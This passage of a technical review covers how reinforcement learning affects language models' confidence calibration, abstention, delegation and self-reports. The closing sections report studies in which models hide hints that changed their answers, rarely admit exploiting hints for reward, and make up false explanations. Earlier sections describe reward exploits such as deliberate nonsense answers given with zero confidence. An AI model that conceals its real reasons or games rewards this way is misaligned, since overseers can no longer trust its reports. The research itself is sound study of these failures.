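| ECE | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.534 → 0.515 |
| PCE | 0.431 → 0.505 | 0.550 → 0.510 |
| AUROC | 0.750 → 0.736 | 0.674 → 0.556 |

ECE improved for both kinds of confidence. Overconfidence, as measured by PCE, got worse for token probabilities and slightly better for stated confidence. The clearest loss was in the AUROC of stated confidence, which fell on all five mathematics tests, from an average of 0.609 to 0.532. After training, stated confidence barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. But in programming, a separate GRPO run raised AUROC on all three tests.

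The case for worse calibration rests mainly on PCE, but the reported PCE values often contradict the paper's own formula. The formula adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so PCE can't be larger than ECE, yet in the table it often is. The researchers must have calculated it differently, perhaps as an average over the overconfident answers alone. The rise in average confidence is also hard to interpret, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. With an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5% on the AIME, ECE would be at least 0.555, but the reported value is 0.370. The confidence and ECE figures must describe different data or different measures of confidence.

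Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. If confident responses are right more often, an update that raises accuracy also raises average confidence, which is the wrong direction for a model that is already overconfident. But the proof treats the model's success rate as a fixed target, although the same update raises it. Let p be the success rate on one question, and let φ₊ and φ₋ be the average confidence in right and wrong responses. For the idealised update in the proof, the two rates of change are

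$$\frac{d\,\text{confidence}}{dt} = p(1-p)(\varphi_+ - \varphi_-), \qquad \frac{d\,\text{accuracy}}{dt} = p(1-p)$$

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the difference in average confidence between correct and incorrect answers, φ₊ − φ₋, can't exceed 1. Accuracy therefore rises at least as fast as confidence. With p = 0.5 and average confidences of 0.95 for correct answers and 0.85 for incorrect ones, it rises ten times as fast. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore shrinks on the question being trained. It can still grow on other questions if the confident manner carries over to them but the gain in accuracy doesn't.

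The AIME results for stated confidence fit this account. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, average confidence rose about 12 points, from about 0.79 to 0.92, while accuracy rose 14 points. Over the same period, the model's confidence became less useful for picking out errors.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared reward schemes with each other rather than models before and after training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets of mathematics and text questions, Qwen3-4B on two and Gemma 4 E2B on one. Each model had to give an answer and state its confidence. One scheme rewarded only correctness. In others, the reward also depended on the stated confidence, as the next section explains.

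The models trained only for correctness tended to be the most overconfident. On BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems, two training schemes that scored confidence left Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct well calibrated and about as accurate as the correctness-only version. The exception was Qwen3-4B on another mathematics set, where many responses didn't follow the required format and so counted as wrong.

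A correctness-only reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so any overconfidence that remains after training must come from the model's earlier habits or from side effects of reinforcing right answers. Because Tan and colleagues mainly compare trained models with each other, their results are stronger evidence that this reward fails to correct overconfidence than that it creates it.

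### Longer reasoning can improve stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models are better calibrated than models without reasoning training. Their calibration also improves as the chain of thought unfolds.

Two further results suggest that the reasoning itself improves calibration. Qwen3 can answer with or without extended reasoning using the same weights, and its stated confidence was significantly better calibrated with it. The researchers also gave ordinary models three examples of slow reasoning on trivia questions, written by one of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, and calibration improved on both datasets and all three measures. Those examples may also have taught the models how to word or choose their confidence, so the Qwen3 comparison better isolates the effect of reasoning.

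A likely explanation is that the model states its confidence after writing out competing answers, failed checks and doubts, so it can take them into account. A short response contains less of this evidence.

This helps reconcile the result with the losses that Ma and colleagues found. They trained and tested Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning switched off and compared it before and after RL, whereas the other paper compares long reasoning with short. RL could make confidence less informative at a given length while longer reasoning makes it more informative. RLVR often lengthens responses too, as it did in R1-Zero, so it could make a reasoning model's confidence more or less informative overall. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test one model before and after RL while holding the length of its reasoning constant.

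The benefit also depends on the task. In Barkan and colleagues' coding experiments, reasoning models estimated their chances of success no more accurately than other models did.

### Questions that have no answer

A model can also show what it knows by declining a question that lacks a definite answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this by removing information from mathematics problems or making it vague or contradictory. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. Without the starting point, the problem has several solutions, including 1 to 69 with 7 erased and 27 to 44 with 37 erased. After ordinary RL, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

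The researchers used PPO to train four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 solvable problems. They told the models to answer "I don't know" when appropriate. On a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before RL and 8% afterwards. The other models' refusal rates also fell, in most cases to about 1% or less. This is expected, since training never rewarded the models for declining a solvable problem.

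The test requires an exact phrase in the answer box, so it would miss a model that detected the flaw but still filled in a number. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but their responses often don't. RL may therefore have changed what the models write more than what they can detect.

The effect comes from what the training rewards rather than from RL itself, and changing the training data or the reward can reverse it. Shi and colleagues restored refusals in three of the four models by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) both reduced wrong answers by rewarding models for admitting uncertainty.

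*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness across a wider range of questions. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with false premises, missing details, outdated information and unknown answers. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were little better at it than smaller ones.

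These findings are compatible with the better calibration of reasoning models. A calibration test on trivia measures how well a model judges its chance of being right when a right answer exists, whereas an unanswerable question tests whether the model will reject the question. Practice on solvable problems teaches a model to keep working until it has an answer, and a longer chain of thought gives it more opportunity to invent an assumption the question lacks.

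### How often leading models guess

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA at their default settings. They published each model's accuracy and its score with a point deducted for each wrong answer. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
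| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

The last column shows how often a model guesses wrongly, rather than declining, when it fails to give the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro knew the most but almost never declined. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, partly because it declined a third of the questions. When told to guess every time, it got 46% right, which means it could answer roughly a quarter of the questions it had declined. It got 55% right on the questions it chose to attempt, so its refusals reflected some knowledge of its limits.

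The models could also change their behaviour when told the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 1, all four scored higher when told about it than when not told. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four still answered questions on which they were not reliable enough, and their scores were negative. Each would have done better by declining every question.

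A simple check removed many of the errors. The researchers had each model answer twice and judge whether its two answers agreed. If the model judged that they didn't, the researchers counted the question as declined. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this improvement.

Newer models have since replaced these four. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the technology website Live in the Future reports its results on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%, which therefore can't be a share of all questions. If it is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, as in the last column of the table, the model gave wrong answers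 to about 38% of all questions. The tests contain different questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but GPT-5.5 seems to have guessed about as readily as GPT-5. This is second-hand evidence about one model, and it doesn't establish how often the leading models of October 2026 guess.

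## Rewards that train a model to judge itself

The obvious way to fix a reward that ignores confidence is to have the model state a probability with each answer and to score both. The scoring rule has to be chosen carefully, because some rules that reward honest confidence also give the model an incentive to answer badly.

### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, analyses what might be wrong with its answer, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

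$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.1, the penalty for a wrong answer is only 0.01.

Suppose the answer has a true chance p of being right. A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one −q², so the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

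For any given answer, the model gets the highest average reward by stating q = p. That average is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. If p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.27. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if it is best, on average, when the stated probability is the true one.

The same formula also weakens the push towards solving hard questions. At a given confidence q, a right answer earns only 2q more than a wrong one. On a question where the model honestly states 5%, that difference is 0.1, compared with 1 under RLVR. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would largely restore the push, but Damani and colleagues left that division out.

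### Why a logarithmic penalty fails

The logarithmic loss from pretraining is also a proper scoring rule. With it, a right answer would earn 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). Honest confidence is again best for any given answer, and its average reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

| True chance of being right | Average reward with the Brier penalty | Average reward with the logarithmic penalty |
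| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model reports zero confidence in it. With the logarithmic penalty, a real attempt with honestly reported confidence earns less than 0 on average whenever its chance of success is below about 0.65, so the model does better by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence. Improvement can even lower the average reward for honest attempts, as when the chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

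Damani and colleagues derived the general condition. If S(q, a) is the penalty, the average reward for honest confidence changes with p at the rate

$$1 - \big[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\big]$$

For the Brier penalty, the difference in brackets is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so an answer that is more likely to be right never has a lower expected reward. For the logarithmic penalty, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. A reward of 5 points for a right answer would confine the problem to chances below about 2%, but no finite reward would remove it.

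They tested this on an artificial task in which the model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it almost always gave the invalid answer −1 with zero confidence, so it had zero accuracy and perfect calibration. The prompt had mentioned that answer, though, which made the exploit easy to find. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse, possibly because deliberately wrong answers never appeared in its rollouts. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

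### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one of these two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

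| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other tests | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a second model to judge its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR reduced accuracy very little here. Part of its gain in calibration comes from simply stating lower confidence. A model that always stated 62% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.24 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.37 for RLVR and 0.21 for RLCR. The rise in AUROC shows that RLCR's stated confidence also became more informative, including on tests unlike the training questions. Its ECE on those tests is still large, at 0.21.

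The RLVR model had not been trained to state its confidence, so Damani and colleagues elicited it by adding a half-finished sentence for the model to complete. Prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt. The RLVR model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA by coincidence. It stated 85–100% confidence on every test, and all the models happened to answer about 90% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly.

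The results for training on mathematics are more mixed. RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 at the same accuracy, but its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a second model that judged the RLVR model's answers. RLCR reached 0.78 only after SFT on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1. Outside mathematics, that version was 43.8% accurate, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without SFT, partly because it tended to put arbitrary numbers in the answer box. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

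### Separating the two goals

Other teams have found that RLCR lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B solved 32.8% of the 2024 AIME after RLCR and 40.0% after plain GRPO. That difference is about two problems out of thirty, and the gap over five mathematics tests was only 0.9 points. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a gap of 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B but more than 7 for a Llama model distilled from R1. One possible cause is the weak reward for success on hard questions.

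Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration, so their method, DCPO, gives each goal its own part of the response. Correctness alone sets the advantage for the reasoning and the answer. A separate reward sets the advantage for the tokens that state the confidence:

$$R_c = -\,|q - t|, \qquad t = \lambda\,\bar{a} + (1-\lambda)\,a$$

Here ā is the fraction of the group's rollouts that were correct. It is a less noisy estimate of the chance of success than a single outcome. But ā is the same for every rollout in the group, so only the individual outcome a can train the model to tell which of its attempts to trust.

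DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Plain GRPO without stated confidence was about as accurate as DCPO, at 60.4%. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258, which is good evidence that separation helps this reward.

However, DCPO uses the absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose λ is 0.5 and 60% of the group's answers are right. The target confidence is then 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an average error of 0.24 if it states 0.6 and 0.20 if it states 0.8, so it gets a higher reward by overstating its confidence. The reward therefore doesn't guarantee the low ECE found in the experiments.

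Lee and Lee address a different weakness, high confidence in answers that rest on bad reasoning. Their model gives separate confidence scores for its reasoning (c_r) and its answer (c_a). They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward. This penalty is proportional to (c_a − c_r)² for right answers and to c_r² for wrong ones. On tests outside mathematics, this reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.20 to 0.16, while AUROC stayed at 0.54.

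Their extra terms reward the model for understating its confidence. With both weights set to 1 and a 50% chance of success, the reward is highest when the model states 40% for its answer and 20% for its reasoning. In an overconfident model, this bias can improve calibration even if the model gets no better at telling which answers are wrong. The unchanged AUROC is consistent with this explanation, though for Qwen3-8B, AUROC on these tests rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69.

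### Confidence without a written number

All these methods have the model write its confidence as text, and a written number is a coarse and noisy signal. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with GRPO, RLCR or DCPO used only a handful of different values, so right and wrong answers often got the same value. Sampling also adds error. If a model's answers are right 80% of the time, randomly writing 0.7 or 0.9 gives an average squared error 0.01 higher than always writing 0.8.

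Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and computes confidence from the probabilities that the model gives them at a fixed place in the response:

$$c = \frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H) + \pi(L)}$$

This value can vary smoothly, and ordinary gradient descent can reduce its squared error directly because no sampling is involved. RL still trains the answer, giving more weight to rollouts whose outcomes differ most from c. Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than the written-number methods on mathematics and code.

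CREDO keeps DCPO's mixed target but replaces the absolute error with the squared error. This removes the reward for exaggeration, but the mixed target still pulls c towards the model's average success rate on the question. With equal weights and groups of eight, if an answer has an 80% chance of being right on a question the model solves 40% of the time, c should be about 0.63. c is also more like a trained gauge, similar to P(IK), than a self-report, and users see it only if the software displays it.

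Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, dispense with the report altogether. They estimate confidence from how far several sampled answers agree in meaning, and they train the model so that this agreement becomes informative. If s is the share of the other answers in the group that match a given one, its reward is

$$R = a + \lambda\,\big[a\,s + (1-a)(1-s)\big]$$

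The reward is higher for right answers that agree with the model's other answers to the same question, and for wrong answers that disagree with them. Plain RLVR gives a wrong answer zero no matter how many others it matches, so a model can settle on a consistent mistake that looks like knowledge.

In a Llama model, this method, called CSR, reduced average ECE over four question sets from 0.19 after RLVR to 0.11 and raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.83, with confidence measured from agreement in both cases. RLCR's stated confidence did worse than CSR, with an ECE of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.70, but this comparison is less even because RLCR's confidence came from a single response.

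CSR can also reward wrong answers more than right ones. Its schedule raises λ during training until it exceeds the weight on correctness, which is 1. If only one answer in a group is right and all the wrong ones differ, the right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns λ, which is more. On hard questions, the model would then gain by giving an unusual wrong answer. The reported losses are small but consistent with this problem. On HotpotQA, all three models that Yu and colleagues trained were less accurate after CSR than after RLVR, by 0.8 to 3.8 points.

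### Rewards for declining

A simpler approach gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate value t for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same scoring rule for benchmarks, on a different scale.

It is also closely related to RLCR. Imagine that a model states a confidence q, and that software then picks t at random between 0 and 1 and submits the answer only if q is greater than t. The average reward over all values of t is

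$$\int_0^q a\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = aq + \frac{1-q^2}{2} = \frac{1 + R_{\text{RLCR}}}{2}$$

RLCR therefore amounts to training with every threshold at once, whereas a fixed reward for declining teaches the model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. Damani and colleagues found that training with t = 0.5 matched RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, but when they made the model answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31 and its AUROC 0.61. This test favors RLCR, which trains the model to state its confidence, and a model trained to decline may still be good at declining.

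The main danger is that the model declines too often too early in training. Qwen2.5-7B started at 39.7% accuracy on HotpotQA, so at t = 0.5 it would have earned more by declining every question than by answering every question. On a question with a 10% chance of success, declining earns 0.5 and trying earns 0.1 on average, so GRPO makes trying rarer. Once every rollout declines, the model stops learning from the question, even if practice would have made it solvable. The HotpotQA run didn't collapse in this way, but Damani and colleagues warn that such rewards can suppress exploration, and say they suit training whose main aim isn't higher accuracy.

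A developer can reduce the risk by starting with a small t and raising it as the model improves, or by adding the reward for declining only after the model has learned to solve the problems.

### Choosing to solve or delegate

These rewards mostly train a model to judge an answer it has already worked out. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* describes training a model to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system.

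To find out which choice was right, the researchers had the original model attempt each question five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded. A multiple-choice science question needed three successes, because guesses are often right. The mathematics rule is generous, because a problem the model solves 20% of the time has a 67% chance of counting as solvable. "Solve" therefore means that the model can solve the problem in a few attempts, but a user with one attempt would want to know how likely that attempt is to succeed.

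They compared four kinds of training on Qwen3 and OLMo2 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Three were forms of SFT, in which the model learned to imitate the label alone, the label preceded by its own explanation, or the label preceded by a stronger model's explanation. In the fourth, GRPO, the model wrote its own explanation and decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. A model learns nothing under GRPO from a group of responses that all get the same reward, so training began with questions on which the model's decisions varied.

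Macro-F1 measures judgement. It scores the "solve" and "delegate" decisions separately, counting both false alarms and misses, and averages the two scores. A model that always chooses to solve gets zero for delegation, so it can't score above 0.5. The table averages the published results over all six models.

| Training | Macro-F1, mathematics | Solving ability kept | Macro-F1, science | Solving ability kept |
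| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| SFT on bare labels | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.39 | 19.9% |
| SFT with the model's own explanations | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| SFT with a stronger model's explanations | 0.71 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
| RL | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

Models trained with RL judged best in most cases and kept their solving ability intact. RL's lead in science was small, and for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on either kind of explanation worked better. Training on bare labels damaged solving ability by widely varying amounts. In mathematics, the two largest Qwen models kept more than 84% of their ability, while OLMo2-7B kept 2.1%. Plausibly, the models lost this ability because they learned to give a one-word verdict where they used to write a solution.

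Stronger versions of SFT narrowed the gap with RL but didn't close it. The researchers tried smaller updates, a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a mixture of judging and solving tasks. On mathematics, the best of these reached a macro-F1 of 0.73 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.75 for the 4-billion one, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for RL in the same experiment. RL's advantage therefore isn't only that it avoids damaging the model.

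A model can choose to solve about the right share of problems but still pick the wrong ones. After SFT with a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve. After RL, 87.8% were right.

A model can use these decisions to delegate hard problems to a larger model. Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% of a set of mathematics problems correctly, and a much larger Qwen model answered 86%. When the small model delegated the problems it had judged too hard, the pair reached 80%, compared with 72% when it delegated the same number at random. *EdgeWise* (2026) reports that getting better at solving problems doesn't teach a model to judge what to delegate. A 9-billion-parameter model that was trained with GRPO to solve problems better, and then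 taught how to delegate, still did worse than one rewarded for choosing the right steps to delegate.

### A target that moves during training

Training a model to judge its ability can change that ability, since the same weights produce both the judgements and the solutions. Suppose a model can solve 80 problems out of 100. Training teaches it to choose "solve" for exactly those 80 but reduces the number it can solve to 30. Its judgement is perfect when scored against the original labels, but at least 50 of its 80 "solve" decisions are wrong given what it can now do.

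*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* therefore gave every trained model five fresh attempts at each test question and scored its decisions against those results. The problem was visible in one model trained on bare labels, whose decisions fitted the old labels better and better while its ability declined.

The average could stay the same even if the model can now solve different questions. The researchers checked for this in eight settings and found that 4.5% of the labels had changed after RL. About 5.4% would change by chance from one set of attempts to another, so they found no sign of a shift.

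This stability allowed their RL to work with labels collected once, at the start. If a developer later trained the model to be much better at mathematics, its old judgements would underestimate its ability. RLCR avoids that problem because it scores each stated confidence against the answer in the same rollout, so the target changes as the model does. Damani and colleagues suggest this constant readjustment may be one reason RLCR's calibration carries over to new tasks.

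### Access to a signal or a sense of difficulty

These better decisions could reflect access to internal signals of what the model knows, or just a better sense of which questions are hard.

Several results in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* rule out the simplest shortcuts. The mathematics test mixed school problems with AIME problems, so a model could score well by recognising the source. When the researchers shuffled decisions among questions from the same source, macro-F1 fell by 3.4 to 9.6 points. The decisions therefore carried some information about individual questions, although most of the score remained after the shuffle. The model also doesn't seem to solve the problem before deciding, because putting the decision before the explanation worked about as well.

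The training carried over to new subjects. Before training, two Qwen models chose to solve all 722 programming problems. Training on mathematics or science alone raised macro-F1 from 0.36 to as much as 0.64 for one model and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the other. Memorised features of mathematics problems can't easily explain this, but either self-knowledge or a general sense of difficulty could. On Omni-MATH, which rates problems by difficulty, one trained model chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest group and 5.8% of the hardest.

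The researchers tested whether the model's decisions reflected knowledge specific to that model by comparing them with its own success rate on the programming problems and with that of an unrelated model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success when OLMoE's success rate was held constant, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success when the model's own was held constant. They also scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher in macro-F1 than a rule that delegated the same number of problems by choosing those OLMoE failed most often.

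They conclude that the decisions track the model's own competence, but one other model is a poor gauge of general difficulty. If the Qwen model's success rate follows general difficulty more closely than OLMoE's does, decisions based only on general difficulty would show the same pattern. An average over many models of similar ability, such as the 20 that Moran and Whiting used, would be a stricter control.

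A probe that left the model's weights unchanged scored about 0.70 on mathematics, well below the RL-trained model. If RL had only taught the model to report an easily read signal, the probe should have scored closer to the trained model. RL may have taught the model to combine several weak clues, possibly including both private signals and public signs of difficulty. A direct test would train two copies of the model with the same RL, one on labels from its own attempts and the other on labels from another model's attempts. If the first copy predicted its own results no better than the second predicted the other model's, there would be little reason to think that the training had given the model access to private signals.

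## Whether a model can report how it reasons and how it was trained

A model that judges well which problems it can solve may still be unable to explain how it solves them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traced how the model adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately, and found two parallel routes. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

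When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before, so the model hadn't switched to the schoolbook method. They also showed that the table features affect the output. In another task, predicting the year in a citation, replacing the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" ones changed the model's answer from 1995 to 1998. The traced circuit is a simplification and may leave out some of what the network does, but nothing in it corresponds to carrying a 1.

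Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. People in the training text often explain addition by carrying digits, so a model that imitates their explanations will say the same. The circuit that does the addition developed because it gave right answers, and no text describes it.

### What makes a report depend on the state it describes

A correct explanation wouldn't have proved much either. If the model did carry the 1, it could still have copied its description from textbooks. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a description has to meet before it counts as introspective:

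| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The description is true. | "I carried the 1", from a model that didn't |
| Grounding | If the internal state were different, the description would change. | "I am a transformer", learned as a phrase |
| Internality | The model doesn't work out its state by reading its own earlier output. | A model notices its odd replies and concludes that someone has manipulated it |
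| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before it says so. | Something pushes the model to say "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with that word |

Grounding is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can change an internal state and see whether the model's report changes with it. Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

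### Why rewarding answers does not teach self-description

RLVR doesn't reward a model for describing its method accurately, just as it doesn't reward accurate confidence. Suppose a model describes its method after each answer, and the description is accurate in one of four correct rollouts and one of four incorrect ones. By the feature formula, the net push on accurate descriptions is zero. Training could therefore make a rare strategy dominant while the model still describes its method as it did after pretraining.

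Unlike an explanation given afterward, reasoning written before the answer can affect the answer, though Yu and colleagues found that sometimes it doesn't. If a model writes "check: 340 + 68 = 408", a reader can see the strategy without the model having to introspect. The written reasoning can still leave out something that decided the answer.

### Hints that change the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. They added hints, such as a user's suggested answer, to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, the chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't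 explain the omissions.

RL on outcomes modestly improved disclosure, and then the improvement levelled off. When RL led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. This is close to a direct test of whether a model describes a strategy it learned through RL.

Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions, each without a hint and with six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young concludes that training method and model family matter more than size, although with 12 models from nine families it's hard to separate the effect of training method from that of family.

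These percentages also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appeal to a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was sometimes barely better than chance. Comparing the 89.9% for a new DeepSeek model with the 39% for R1 in the earlier study is therefore not a reliable measure of progress.

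Reasoning models write their chain of thought separately from the answer they show the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both parts for references to the hint in 10,506 cases where the hint had changed the answer:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Chain of thought mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Chain of thought omits it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

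When the chain of thought mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time. Young found a similar gap and suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. Both results come from keyword searches, which can't show that models do this. A chain of thought that says "The user thinks it's B" mentions the hint without giving it as the reason for choosing B, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. The table shows, however, that a user who reads only the answers would miss most of the hints that appear in the reasoning.

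### Asking a model why it left something out

A model may fail to mention what influenced its answer because it had no reason to bring it up, so some researchers ask it directly. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without any intervention, more than 99% of the lists included the expected item, which in this example was Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's chain of thought telling it to avoid Einstein, let it continue, and asked why Einstein was missing. Some of the inserted sentences gave a plausible reason for avoiding him, such as that propagandists had co-opted his name, while others gave an extreme one, hatred of humans.

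| Model | Lists without the item, extreme reason | Disclosed | Lists without the item, plausible reason | Disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 5.1% | 56.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 17.9% | 92.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 1.0% | 86.1% | 14.2% |

The models usually made up another explanation, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong because they had inserted the cause themselves.

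Disclosure may be somewhat higher than the table suggests. The paper says the question was asked when the item was missing, but it counts follow-ups to all 30,000 lists, including those that still contained the item. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures came from lists without the item, its disclosure rate on those lists would rise to 63% for plausible reasons but only to 7% for extreme ones, so it would still rarely repeat an offensive reason. The size of this gap suggests that training in what is acceptable to say affects the models' reports, in addition to any lack of access to the cause.

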